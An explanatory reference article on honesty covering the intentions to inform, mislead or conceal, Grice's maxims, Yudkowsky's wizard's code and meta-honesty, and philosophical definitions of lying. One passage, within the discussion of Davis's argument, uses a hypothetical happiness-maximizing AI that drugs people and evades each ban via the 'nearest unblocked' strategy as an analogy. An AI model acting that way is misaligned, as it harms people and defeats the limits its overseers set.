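# Honesty and the intentions to inform, mislead or conceal

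## What are the three intentions?

On an everyday definition, an honest person tells the truth and does not deceive. (LessWrong's *Honesty*, a reference page on an online forum about clear thinking, gives almost the same words.) A person can meet one of these conditions without the other, by deceiving someone with true sentences or by saying something false in good faith. One response is to consider what the speaker is trying to do to the listener's beliefs. A speaker with intent to inform wants to improve them, one with intent to mislead wants to distort them, and one with intent to conceal wants to keep them from changing.

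### Where the wording comes from

The three-way wording grew out of an argument on LessWrong. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed a "wizard's code" of honesty, the rule of never saying anything false. Zack M. Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful...* (2019) that such a rule leaves a speaker plenty of room to deceive. He mentioned "intent to inform" in passing, as something a speaker may lack while following the rule, but did not define it. He came closest when he remarked that speech can serve purposes other than giving listeners information that helps them predict what they will experience. He also admitted that he had no better theory of honesty.

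A reader then suggested in a comment that "intent to inform" made more sense alongside "intent to misinform" and "intent to conceal". The reader also mentioned related intents, such as the intent to aggrandize oneself or to seduce, and left them for another time while granting that they are almost always present. The reader then turned to the Quaker William Penn, whose maxims allow an honest person to keep secrets. The comment did not define the three intentions or develop them into a theory.

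The same split appears outside the forum. A passage in *The Ways We Lie* on how children learn to deceive lists three options: to inform, to conceal information, or to misinform. According to the passage, a child cannot choose among them without first understanding that other people act on their beliefs, including false ones. A speaker with any of the three intentions needs some idea of what the listener currently thinks.

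### Definitions

A speaker who intends to inform aims to bring a listener's beliefs closer to what the speaker believes is true. A speaker who intends to mislead ("misinform" in the comment) aims to give the listener a belief the speaker thinks is false, or to leave such a belief in place, by any means, including true sentences. A speaker who intends to conceal aims to keep the listener from learning something the speaker believes.

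Concealing is narrower than withholding, which means not saying something one believes, for any reason, including that it never came to mind. According to a review of Tom Carson's book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson gives separate definitions of withholding information, concealing it, telling a half-truth and keeping someone in the dark. Some philosophers use "conceal" only for hiding that deceives, but here the word also covers open refusals.

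Notation specific to this reference helps show where these definitions are precise and where they aren't. The speaker's credence in a claim, *s*, is how probable the speaker thinks the claim is, from 0 to 1. The listener starts with credence *h0*, and the speaker wants the listener to end up with credence *h1*.

- To inform is to aim at an *h1* nearer to *s* than *h0* was: |*h1* − *s*| < |*h0* − *s*|.
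- To mislead is to aim at an *h1* further from *s*: |*h1* − *s*| > |*h0* − *s*|.
- To conceal is to aim at *h1* = *h0*, when disclosure would have moved the listener towards *s*.

Suppose a man selling a used car knows that the gearbox slips. His credence that it does is 0.95. The buyer has heard nothing about the gearbox, but she knows what used cars are like, so her credence starts at 0.3. If the seller tells her about the fault, he is aiming at about 0.95, which would close the gap between them from 0.65 to zero. If he tells her that the gearbox is perfect, he is aiming at perhaps 0.05, which would widen the gap to 0.90. If he hopes that the subject won't come up, he is aiming at 0.3. In each case *h1* is the credence he is aiming at, and the buyer may end up with a different one, so he still meant to mislead her even if she doesn't believe his denial.

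The arithmetic is cruder than the verbal definitions and gives the wrong result in a few cases. If the buyer arrives convinced that the gearbox is sound, at 0.02, and the seller wants her to stay convinced, then *h1* = *h0*, which counts as concealment under the notation. Under the verbal definitions it counts as misleading, because he aims to leave her with a belief he thinks is false. The numbers can't distinguish a seller who wants the buyer to be wrong from one who only wants to keep his business private. Where the two versions conflict, the verbal definitions should take precedence.

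Exaggeration also causes problems. Suppose a mechanic thinks it 0.7 likely that the gearbox is failing but says it certainly is, hoping to raise the buyer's credence to 0.99. If she started at 0.3, the gap between her credence and his shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29, so he counts as informing her. If she started at 0.5, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.29, so he counts as misleading her, even though he said the same thing and overstated his confidence by the same amount. The notation also doesn't represent how the listener gets to *h1*, so a speaker who frightens or flatters someone into the right credence counts as informing them.

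All three definitions depend on how the listener's belief compares with the speaker's, not on whether the gearbox really slips. Honesty, as used here, means that what people convey matches what they believe, while accuracy means that it matches the world. In *Notes on Honesty*, David Gross (2020) similarly distinguishes getting to know the truth, which is most of what LessWrong is about, from communicating it, which is where honesty applies.

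Honesty and accuracy can fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each failure. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it, but it is false, so he is inaccurate but hasn't lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him. Ibbieta's statement was true, but on the traditional definition of lying it was still a lie. In the notation, he was trying to move the guards' belief away from his own *s*, and it ended up at the truth only because he was mistaken about where Gris was. The intent to inform therefore doesn't guarantee good information. A seller who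 sincerely thinks that a slipping gearbox is fine, and says so, fully meets the definition of intending to inform.

### How a listener gets more than the words

Telling the buyer about the fault and denying it are easy to classify because the seller states the relevant claim. Suppose instead that she asks whether the gearbox is all right, and he truthfully answers, "It was serviced last month." His answer does not mention the gearbox, but most buyers would be reassured about it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how this happens.

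Grice observed that conversation is usually cooperative, and that each person assumes the other is contributing what their shared purpose requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the more specific expectations that come with it into four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means not saying what you believe false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
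- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which covers avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

The maxims also apply outside language. Grice compared them with what we expect from someone helping with a practical job. Someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who asks for sugar doesn't expect salt, and a cook who is mixing ingredients doesn't need a good book at that moment. Some maxims matter more than others. People criticize a speaker more for saying something he believes is false than for being long-winded.

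Grice's maxims are a fair description of how someone who intends to inform would talk. Grice himself acknowledged that he had written them as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information. He thought this was too narrow, since people also talk to influence what others do.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* adds that people do this constantly and mostly without noticing. In Grice's simplest example, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. So the driver infers that the garage is probably open and has petrol, although the passer-by said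 neither.

The buyer's reasoning about the service follows the same steps. The seller has told her the car had a service last month. She has no reason to think he isn't cooperating. His answer would be irrelevant unless he thought the service settled her question about the gearbox. He knows she can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop her. So she concludes that he means the gearbox is fine.

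Every step after the first depends on the buyer's presumption that the seller is cooperating, and she will draw the same inference even if he isn't. Grice wrote that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim "will be liable to mislead". He also pointed out that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. Implicatures can be cancelled, however. "It was serviced last month, but they didn't look at the gearbox" contains the same true statement without falsely reassuring the buyer. A seller who wanted to inform her could easily have added those words, so leaving them out is decent evidence about what he wanted.

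Speakers can use implicature to inform as well as to deceive. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who is applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher obviously knows more and is obviously choosing not to say it, so the reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy, as the teacher intended. The teacher informs the reader by openly flouting a maxim.

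### Placing the seller's replies

If the seller mentioned the service in order to reassure the buyer, he meant to mislead her, but only about the gearbox. His reply informs her about the service, since it raises her credence that the car was serviced recently, which he believes. It also lowers her credence that the gearbox slips, which he believes too. An intention to inform or mislead is always about a particular claim, so there is usually no answer to whether an utterance as a whole was meant to inform.

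The Indiana Supreme Court considered a similar exchange in *Kesling v. Hubler Nissan, Inc* (2013), in an opinion by Justice Rush. A dealer had advertised an inexpensive used car as a "Sporty Car at a Great Value Price". When a buyer asked why it idled roughly, the dealer said it "would just need a tune-up". The court treated the advertisement as puffery, because no reasonable buyer would take it as a promise about performance or safety. (In the notation, a reasonable buyer who reads it stays at *h0*, whatever *h1* the dealer was aiming at.) But the court let a fraud claim over the tune-up answer go forward, because that answer could be fraudulent coming from a dealer who had inspected the car and should have known that it had serious problems. "Should have known" is a looser standard than the three definitions use, since they depend on what the seller actually believed.

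Silence is harder to classify because people stay silent for different reasons. If the buyer never asks, the seller may have forgotten about the gearbox, in which case he intends nothing by his silence. He may want her not to find out, which is concealment. Or he may be counting on her to reason that a decent seller would have mentioned a fault, in which case he is using his silence to mislead. Silence can also answer a question. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a Californian case cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prospective juror sat still and did not raise his hand in response to questions. This counted in law as a "no", and he was guilty of perjury.

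The last reply, "I don't discuss repairs", is what Grice called opting out. His example was "my lips are sealed". The seller conceals openly by announcing that he won't cooperate on this point, so the buyer has no ground for the inference that reassured her before. But she may well move from 0.3 to 0.6 on hearing it, and the seller will then have revealed something without intending to inform her. He could avoid that by saying the same about every car he sells, including the good ones. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can keep up such a policy with full consistency, because the refusal would have to cover every situation in which the speaker might have had something to hide, and there are too many of them.

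Misleading and concealing may not be intentions at the same level, either. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) treat hiding the truth as the goal, and lying, misleading and being uninformative as three ways to reach it. In Grice's terms, lying breaks the maxim of quality, an uninformative reply breaks relevance and quantity, and misleading covertly breaks quantity. They first asked 96 psychology students to choose replies in various scenarios. In one, a man won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students chose the full truth and a misleading truth ("I won $2000 playing Poker") 37% of the time each, an uninformative remark 15% and an outright lie 10%.

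In the main experiments, participants played a pirate who had to give an explorer a true hint about which of four treasure maps was genuine. The more false maps a misleading hint ruled out, the less often they chose it over an uninformative one. Telling participants how many deceivers were in the pirate's crew made no difference to their choices. A second group was told outright whether the explorer expected the hint to come from a teammate or an opponent, and they misled far more often when the explorer expected a teammate and so was trusting. The situations were imagined and the game ruled out lying, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people mislead in life. The results do show people switching between misleading and saying nothing useful while their underlying goal stays the same.

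Ransom and colleagues model that goal with a single parameter, α. When the truth is *h*, the sender picks a hint *x* with a probability proportional to P(*h* | *x*)^α, where P(*h* | *x*) is how strongly the receiver would believe the truth after hearing the hint. A sender with a positive α favours hints that reveal the truth, one with a negative α favours hints that hide it, and one with an α of zero chooses at random. The model has no separate setting for wanting to leave the receiver's belief unchanged. Instead, a sender with a negative α misleads a trusting receiver and gives uninformative hints to a suspicious one. A seller who wants to hide the truth could therefore say "It was serviced last month" when the buyer seems trusting and "I don't discuss repairs" when she seems suspicious.

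## Is it enough never to say anything false?

Yudkowsky took the idea of the wizard's code from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which a wizard may keep the truth to himself or tell it in subtle ways, but "if he says a thing the thing is as he says". The code forbids false statements but doesn't require an intent to inform. A seller who truthfully tells a worried buyer "It was serviced last month" has therefore kept the code, whatever his aim.

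### The wizard's code

The fuller wording in *Meta-Honesty* forbids saying something you believe is literally false if listeners will probably go on thinking you believe it. This allows quotations and jokes, even jokes that listeners take ten seconds to get. But one reader pointed out that a man everybody takes for a liar would count as literally honest whatever he said, since nobody would think he believed it. The reader concluded that the definition needed to mention intent as well as what listeners will think.

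Yudkowsky saw three large benefits in the code. First, other people can believe the speaker more easily, because he is less likely to break a rule he obviously takes very seriously than to tell an ordinary lie, though Yudkowsky granted that the wider social gains might be wishful thinking. Second, asking whether every sentence is literally true trains the speaker to notice small distortions in his own thinking. Third, Yudkowsky thought the code was good for his soul, and perhaps for other people's.

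The habit of checking that what one says is literally true can push a speaker towards informing. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty* describes starting to say that he will do something later, noticing that the promise is false, and instead telling the other person his actual credence, which is only 30% that he will remember without a prompt.

Yudkowsky had never recommended the code to anyone, though, because it is much easier for some people than for others. A person who feels terrible and is asked "How are you?" has about a second to find a reply that is both true and socially acceptable. Yudkowsky can usually manage "Getting along", but he has unusual verbal ability, and his income doesn't depend on people who would mind an odd answer.

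He also admits that he would break the code by lying if the Gestapo asked whether he was hiding Jews in his attic, since refusing to confirm or deny it wouldn't save anyone. So "never say anything false" doesn't accurately describe how he would behave, and that bothered him.

His last worry was that the code might not benefit anyone else. The economist Robin Hanson had drawn attention to *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Communicators often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while the people receiving the information often thought the opposite. A speaker who keeps the code by staying silent may therefore be protecting his own conscience in a way that is worse for the listener.

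### Meta-honesty

Yudkowsky's replacement, meta-honesty, requires a speaker to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, to be frank and accurate about when he would lie. He may lie to the Gestapo about the attic, but he may never assure anyone that he wouldn't lie in a situation where he would.

Suppose a friend asks such a speaker what he did last night, and he says he stayed at home. If she knows his policy, she can rule out the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. She can also rule out a secret date, because he would have told her he couldn't say where he was. But she can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from the police, since he would lie to protect someone's freedom.

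Some invented numbers make the effect clearer. Before asking, the friend thinks it 90% likely that he was at home, 6% that he was at the cinema, 3% that he was on a date and 1% that he was hiding someone. He would give the same answer if he was at home or hiding someone, and would not give it in the other two cases. So she drops those two and rescales what is left:

- at home: 0.90 / 0.91 ≈ 0.989
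- hiding someone: 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 0.011

The odds between these two are 90 to 1 both before and after his answer, so it gives her no evidence against the thing he would lie about. Yudkowsky first called the idea the "Bayesian code of honesty", on the theory that his sentences would never be evidence in the wrong direction. That theory is slightly too generous, because if the speaker really was hiding someone, his answer still raised the friend's credence that he was at home from 0.90 to 0.989 by ruling out the other explanations.

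Yudkowsky accepts that the answer is still deception, since real friends don't do this arithmetic, and even someone who has discussed the code at length won't think of fugitives every time. He therefore wants each lie to be one that the speaker would defend in public, to people who have never heard of meta-honesty. He also bars questioners from using hypothetical questions to find out facts. For example, they shouldn't ask a suspect "Would you lie about having robbed a bank?", and the suspect may decline to answer.

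*Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025) describes one person's attempt to live this way. The author became more honest, having previously invented excuses for lateness and pretended to have heard of things. But hardly anyone asked when the author would lie, and those who did were mostly playing, with questions like whether the author would admit to a murder. The author could recall one serious inquiry. On about four occasions, somebody clearly gave the author's word more weight because of the policy, and the author valued all the known benefits at less than a thousand dollars. People already trusted the author not to lie to them lightly, and their doubts were about the author's competence and knowledge, which a code of honesty doesn't address.

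This is a single case, and the author found the policy of little use outside a circle in the San Francisco Bay Area and doesn't recommend meta-honesty to most people. Still, the case suggests that most of the benefit came from paying attention to lying, and that the promise about hypotheticals added little.

Pace thought meta-honesty was a natural extension of honesty for an individual, but that a community could not yet enforce it. On first reading, he took it to mean that you may lie as long as you are open about it, which Yudkowsky had denied in capital letters. He expected people who knew the word but not the details to accuse one another of violations that were really misunderstandings.

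### True on which reading?

Davis thought that both the code and its replacement focused on the wrong danger. He first questioned what "literally true" means. Ordinary truthful speech is full of metaphor. If a member of a study group says "Look how far we've come today!", nobody calls her a liar just because the group hasn't left the room. Exaggeration is less innocent, because saying "Everybody knows that" can silence someone trying to tell people something they don't know. If anyone objects, the speaker can retreat to "most people know".

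The question "Is this statement actually and literally true?" could be either of two tests. A statement passes the strict test if it is true as the audience will interpret it, and the loose test if any possible interpretation makes it true. The strict test is hard to apply because it requires judging what other people will understand. The loose test is so easy to pass that even the seller's flat denial, "The gearbox is fine", might pass it, since the sentence is true if "fine" means fine for a car of that age.

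Davis added that people seldom need an outright, unambiguous lie, and that he couldn't remember his last one. Another reader recalled lying two days earlier about bringing board games to a family Christmas, because the games were presents, and a third pointed out how often people falsely claim to have read terms and conditions. Outright lies may be more common than Davis supposed, but neither example gives much support to the view that they are the main threat to honest discussion.

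He then borrows an idea from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Suppose designers build an AI to maximize happiness and it starts giving people heroin. If they forbid heroin, it switches to cocaine. If they ban a whole list of drugs, it researches new ones or pays people to take heroin themselves. The bans remove methods without changing the system's aim, so it moves to the "nearest unblocked" strategy, which will probably be bad too.

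Davis argues that people behave similarly. Nearly everything people say serves some purpose besides informing, if only because they prefer truths that make them look good. If a speaker doesn't intend to inform, but feels bound to be honest and thinks that honesty means not lying, he won't say anything false. He will drift towards the permitted form of deception closest to a lie, such as selective reporting or a misleading implicature, and if the incentives are strong enough, he will get a lot of practice. The exercise that Yudkowsky thought would help a speaker think clearly could instead make him very good at misleading people while he remains proud of his honesty.

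Davis thinks people can slip into the same reasoning about promises of secrecy. Someone who has promised not to share "the content" of a conversation may decide that the promise covers only the exact words, and that a paraphrase is fine.

Davis calls this a hypothesis, and neither he nor Yudkowsky has data on how the code affects the people who follow it. The pirate experiments described earlier give it some support, since players limited to true hints often misled with them. But the experiments didn't test whether people become better at misleading over time, or whether the same participants would have lied if they could. Another reader noticed a weak point in the analogy. An AI system may keep searching for a way round a ban, whereas people have limited willpower and sometimes give up when deception becomes inconvenient. A rule against lying could therefore prevent some deception by making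 it more work.

### The Institute's statement on Rearden Metal

Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A railroad is about to build a line with a new alloy, Rearden Metal, when the government's State Science Institute issues a warning against it. The Institute's leaders are embarrassed that private industry invented the alloy and their own metallurgists didn't. The warning horrifies Eddie Willers, who works for the railroad, partly because he can find nothing in it to refute.

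Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted the statement about the alloy. The alloy has beaten steel on every available test, but the scientist's boss expects the statement to make it look bad, and the scientist's career will suffer if it doesn't. He is an idealist, so after each sentence he stops and asks whether it is literally true.

| Claim in the statement | Literally true? | What a newspaper reader would probably conclude | What the scientist believes |
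|---|---|---|---|
| After heavy use a sudden fissure may appear, nobody can predict when | Yes, it is possible | Engineers have some reason to expect cracks | No test gave any reason to expect them |
| Nobody can entirely discount an unknown molecular reaction | Yes, since the chance isn't zero | Something has raised the suspicion of a reaction | Nothing singles this possibility out |
| The metal is demonstrably strong, but questions remain about unusual stress | Yes, some questions always remain | The strength comes with a weakness | The metal is better than steel in every respect tested |
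| No evidence supports a ban, but further study would be of value | Yes, as it nearly always would be | Sensible people should wait | The results so far favour using it |

Every sentence follows the wizard's code, at least on the loose test. But an engineer could write much the same four sentences about almost any new material, so they tell the reader little about this one.

The scientist's intention looks quite different. Suppose his credence that the metal is safe to build with is 0.98. A reader who has heard good things about the metal might start at 0.8, and the scientist is writing to bring her down to perhaps 0.4. By the definitions used here, he intends to mislead her. (Davis thinks that such aims are often unconscious, which makes them harder to attribute to anyone.) A scientist who intended to inform her could have kept all four sentences and added a fifth saying that the metal had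 outperformed steel on every test.

The statement also does badly on the strict test of literal truth, because readers of an official warning take "may" to mean that there is some reason to believe the claim. So a speaker who wants the wizard's code to exclude such statements can adopt the strict test. But then he has to consider what his listeners will come to believe and whether he believes it himself, which is most of what an intention standard would require.

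One reviewer of Davis's essay thought that meta-honesty already handled the example, because anyone in a room with the scientist could ask whether he would write misleading statements to please his employer, then discount the warning accordingly. That might work in person, but people who read about Rearden Metal in the afternoon paper can't question the scientist, and most of them don't know they should.

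The first half of meta-honesty offers a better defence, since an unusually honest person presumably wouldn't have written the statement at all. But this defence depends on what makes someone unusually honest, which Yudkowsky doesn't define. If it is that she doesn't try to give readers beliefs she thinks are false, then meta-honesty rules out the Institute's statement only because it already includes a standard about intentions.

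### Can other people check an intention?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed with Davis that the Institute's statement was misleading and bad, but doubted that a community could punish such statements without also punishing honest people. His argument rests on a framework he set out in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Axiology is the study of which states of the world are better than others. Morality turns axiology's unlimited demands into rules that ordinary people can follow and hold one another to. Law turns some of those rules into a form that police and courts can enforce.

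The rules get cruder at each stage so that people can apply them. The world might be better if you gave away everything, but Alexander's moral rule is to give 10%, and the law doesn't require you to give anything. For sex, the moral standard is that both people are mature enough to consent. Alexander wouldn't trust police officers and judges to assess maturity case by case, so he thinks the law is right to use a fixed age, even though it gets some cases wrong in both directions.

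Applied to speech, "don't be misleading" is the ideal and "don't tell lies" is the moral rule. In Alexander's account, the law forbids only outright lies under oath or in formal police interviews. The wizard's code is a stricter moral rule than most people keep, but it still falls far short of the ideal. This defence doesn't depend on misleading being less wrong than lying. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, argues that there are no grounds for thinking that misleading is morally preferable to lying. Alexander could agree and still want the enforceable rule to cover only lies, because people can recognize lies more reliably.

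He gives an example from his own practice. When patients ask for the newest drug, he tells them that it has passed a few small trials without catastrophe, but that dangerous problems quite often come to light in a drug's first year or two on the market. Unless there is a strong reason to prefer the new drug, he advises staying with one that doctors have used for decades. He says this sincerely, and it sounds a lot like what the Institute said about Rearden Metal. He thinks a crowd trying to ruin the Institute's reputation would probably ruin his too.

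Simple arithmetic is on his side. Suppose that 1,000 experts issue cautious statements, that 900 of them are sincere and 100 want to mislead, and that the public judges intentions correctly 80% of the time. The public will condemn 80 of the misleaders and 180 of the sincere, so about 69% of the people it condemns will be innocent. (These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise wherever most speakers are sincere and the judges are fallible.)

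An exchange between the two men shows how hard the judging can be. Davis had written that the scientist in his story wasn't a "bad person", and Alexander cited this as the verdict people are supposed to reach under ordinary morality. Davis replied that the line was mostly a strategic concession to stop readers from feeling accused and changing the subject, and he admitted that this was a mild case of what he was complaining about. Alexander is a careful reader, but he couldn't have told from the sentence that it was mostly strategic.

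Outsiders can judge a speaker's intention better when they have more evidence than the sentence itself. Alexander's speech includes a claim about how often new drugs turn out to be dangerous, which a patient could look up, while the Institute gives no frequencies. He could also show that he gives the same speech about other new drugs. An investigator could ask whether the Institute issues similar warnings about alloys from its own metallurgy department, and could compare the statement with the laboratory results. Courts examine this sort of evidence in more cases than Alexander allows. The Indiana court let a fraud claim proceed over the dealer's "tune-up" answer, even though it wasn't given under oath. But people arguing about someone's reputation usually can't call for documents and hear witnesses as a court can.

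A literal-truth rule is also harder to check than it looks. The wizard's code forbids saying what the speaker *believes* is false, so proving that a statement is false doesn't prove a breach, because he may have been mistaken. The rule does make it easy for an accused speaker to clear himself, since a charge of lying will nearly always fail if he can show that what he said was true. There is no such quick defence against a charge of intending to mislead, which is a serious drawback if the people bringing the charges are careless or hostile.

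Davis has no enforceable rule to replace the code, and he grants that the code is most useful where intentions are worst. Friends usually gain when their friends have accurate beliefs, so they hardly need a rule. But an enemy who may only select damaging truths can do less harm than one who may also invent things. A suspicious buyer who knows that the seller keeps the code, but trusts nothing else about him, can ask outright whether the gearbox slips. If it does, he has to admit it or avoid the question, and she can draw her own conclusion if he avoids it.

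Readers of the Institute's warning could similarly reason that the metal must be pretty good if people who badly wanted to discredit it, and who wouldn't lie, could come up with nothing worse. Davis makes this point but adds that the public won't draw the inference, because people greatly trust an institution that claims to be devoted to science. A rule against false statements helps suspicious listeners much more than it helps a buyer who hears "It was serviced last month" and stops asking.

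## Does a lie need an intention to deceive?

The wizard's code forbids false statements whatever the speaker's aim, but philosophers have usually made the aim part of the definition of a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition: you lie when you make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. If this is right, every liar intends to mislead, so anyone who judges honesty by intentions will condemn every lie. Over the past twenty years, though, many philosophers have come to think that some liars don't intend to deceive anybody.

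### The traditional definition

The definition has four conditions.

- Statement: the speaker has to state something, in words or other conventional signs. A nod in answer to a question counts, and so does Morse code. Wearing a wedding ring when you aren't married doesn't, and neither does leaving something out.
- Untruthfulness: the speaker has to believe that the statement is false.
- Addressee: the speaker has to be telling somebody. Suppose two men believe that the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up. He may deceive the agents, but he hasn't lied to them, because he wasn't addressing them.
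- Intention to deceive: the speaker has to want the addressee to believe the statement.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares several attempts to write such definitions in logic. The one that best fits these conditions comes from Sakama and colleagues:

Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp

Here *i* is the speaker, *j* is the listener and *p* is the statement. The speaker communicates *p* to the listener (C), believes that *p* is false (B), and intends the listener to believe *p* (I). Most of the dispute is about whether the definition should include the last condition. Without it, actors, novelists and people telling jokes would all be liars, because they also say things they believe are false. A definition that drops the intention needs another way to exclude them.

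Philosophers who think a lie needs an intention to deceive disagree about what the liar has to intend. Suppose a crime boss secretly believes that one of his henchmen is a police informant, and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." He can't hope that the henchman will believe this, but he wants the henchman to think that *he* believes it. On the traditional definition he hasn't lied, which seems wrong, so some of its defenders accept either aim. In the notation, they allow IᵢBⱼBᵢp (the speaker intends the listener to believe that the speaker believes *p*) as an alternative to the last term. On either definition the boss intends to mislead, since he wants to give the henchman a belief he thinks is false, though it is about what the boss believes rather than about informants.

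### Can a true statement be a lie?

None of the four conditions requires the statement to be false, which is why Ibbieta's accidentally true answer in *The Wall* still counted as a lie. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson, disagree. *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn's overview for a 2025 volume, retells Carson's example of two friends whose fishing lines have crossed. One has caught a big fish but thinks he caught the little one. He tells his father that he caught a very large fish, meaning to deceive him. Carson thinks that he only tried to lie. Andreas Stokke's example suggests instead that a true statement can be a lie. Thomas lives in an age when people believe that wet dirt produces rats, and he believes it too. He wants his friend Robert to fail an exam, so he tells him that rats are born from other rats. Thomas seems to have lied, even though later discoveries showed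 that his statement was true.

Surveys of ordinary people mostly favour Stokke, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Turri and Turri described a speaker whose intended falsehood turned out to be true, more than 80% of participants said he had lied. The researchers then offered a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", and 90% chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that people chose that answer to acknowledge that the statement was true. When they added to both options that his statement had turned out to be true, a clear majority said he had lied.

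Lying and intent to mislead are alike on this point, because both depend on what the speaker believes. The main problem with the traditional definition is its fourth condition.

### The student and the dean

Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean has conclusive evidence of it. But the dean is afraid of lawsuits and punishes only students who confess, so the student tells him, "I did not cheat." In Carson's other example, a man saw a murder, and he and the investigator both know that a video clearly shows he saw it. The murderer has threatened to kill the man if he talks, so he says, "I didn't see any murder."

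Philosophers call these bald-faced lies, meaning lies told when speaker and listener both believe that the speaker is lying. Most people at first think the student and the witness are lying, but it is hard to find an intention to deceive in either of them. The witness wants to stay alive, and he would be no worse off if the investigator believed none of his testimony. He also can't rationally try to deceive the investigator when he thinks that is impossible. Carson adds that a hard-boiled student might even enjoy the dean's knowing that he is guilty.

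The student's denial is also an awkward case for the intentions to inform, mislead or conceal. Suppose the dean's credence that the student cheated is 0.99 before the denial, and the student expects it to stay there. Then he isn't trying to inform or mislead the dean about the cheating. He isn't concealing it either, since by admitting it, he would tell the dean nothing the dean doesn't already believe. If the denial is a lie, the student has none of the three intentions about the claim he is making.

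### What could take the place of the intention?

Philosophers who count the student as a liar need another way to distinguish him from an actor or a joker. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects their proposals.

- Carson requires a guarantee. The speaker makes a false statement that he doesn't believe, in a setting where making it *warrants* its truth, which means promising, usually implicitly, that it is true. He must also not think that he is giving no such promise. (Carson is willing to drop the requirement that the statement be false.)
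- Jennifer Saul makes the speaker's own view of the setting decisive. He says something he believes is false and takes himself to be in a setting where statements carry that guarantee. She excludes slips of the tongue, metaphor, exaggeration and irony.
- Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe. For him, a statement is an assertion only if someone who had nothing else to go on might believe it.
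- Don Fallis first required the speaker to state something he believes is false while also believing that Grice's norm against doing so is in force. In a later version, the speaker intends to break the norm against *communicating* something false, and to break it by communicating that statement.
- Stokke requires the speaker to say something he believes is false and to propose that it become common ground. A claim is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, and everyone believes that everyone does.

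Fallis changed his definition of lying because of Mark Antony's speech over Caesar's body. Antony says Brutus is an honourable man, doesn't believe it, and knows that he is supposed to say only what he believes. But he expects the crowd to take him to mean the opposite, so he isn't trying to communicate anything false.

All of these philosophers want to count the student as a liar because he goes on record with something he doesn't believe, but it is less clear that their definitions do so. Carson discusses two cynical negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. When one says "That is the highest I can go," Carson thinks the negotiator guarantees nothing and so doesn't lie. But the student knows that the dean knows his statement is false, so he seems to be in the same position. Saul has similar trouble with citizens of a totalitarian state who recite slogans that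 nobody believes, and she finds it somewhat reasonable to say that they aren't lying.

Stokke's proposal avoids promises, but people can easily accept things for the purposes of a conversation. Two guests at a party may agree to talk about "the man drinking a martini" although both know he isn't drinking one. If a pretence like that is enough for common ground, then proposing something as common ground isn't the same as asserting it. If more is needed, the student may not be proposing it, because he doesn't expect the dean to accept it in any serious way.

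Under the dean's policy, a denial protects the student whether or not anyone believes it, so he is using the official force of an assertion. The negotiator's remark has no comparable force if the other side ignores it. This difference may help, because it fits the idea of going on record better than the idea of a promise that invites trust.

### Attempts to save the intention

Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that the student doesn't assert anything. Ishani Maitra argues that he only acts as if he were making an assertion. Others argue that the witness doesn't genuinely assert anything because he speaks under threat of death. Mahon uses "assertionism" for the view that asserting something includes intending the listener to believe it on the strength of the speaker's assurance. On that view, a speaker can't assert anything to a listener he is certain won't believe him.

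Viebahn answers that we can respond to the student as we would to any assertion. The dean can sensibly ask, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", but it would be odd to ask an actor playing Hamlet whether he is sure he is the Prince of Denmark. This is decent but not decisive evidence, since a dean who already knows the answer would presumably be asking to put pressure on the student.

Another reply is that bald-faced liars do hope to deceive. Suppose a wife catches her husband with betting tickets from that afternoon's races, and he tells her that he wasn't gambling. Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, grants that a desperate man might hope to make her slightly less sure, perhaps by adding that the tickets belong to a friend. If he is trying to lower her credence that he gambled from 0.99 to 0.95, he intends to mislead her slightly. That seems right about some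 gamblers, but it doesn't cover a student who is happy for the dean to know the truth.

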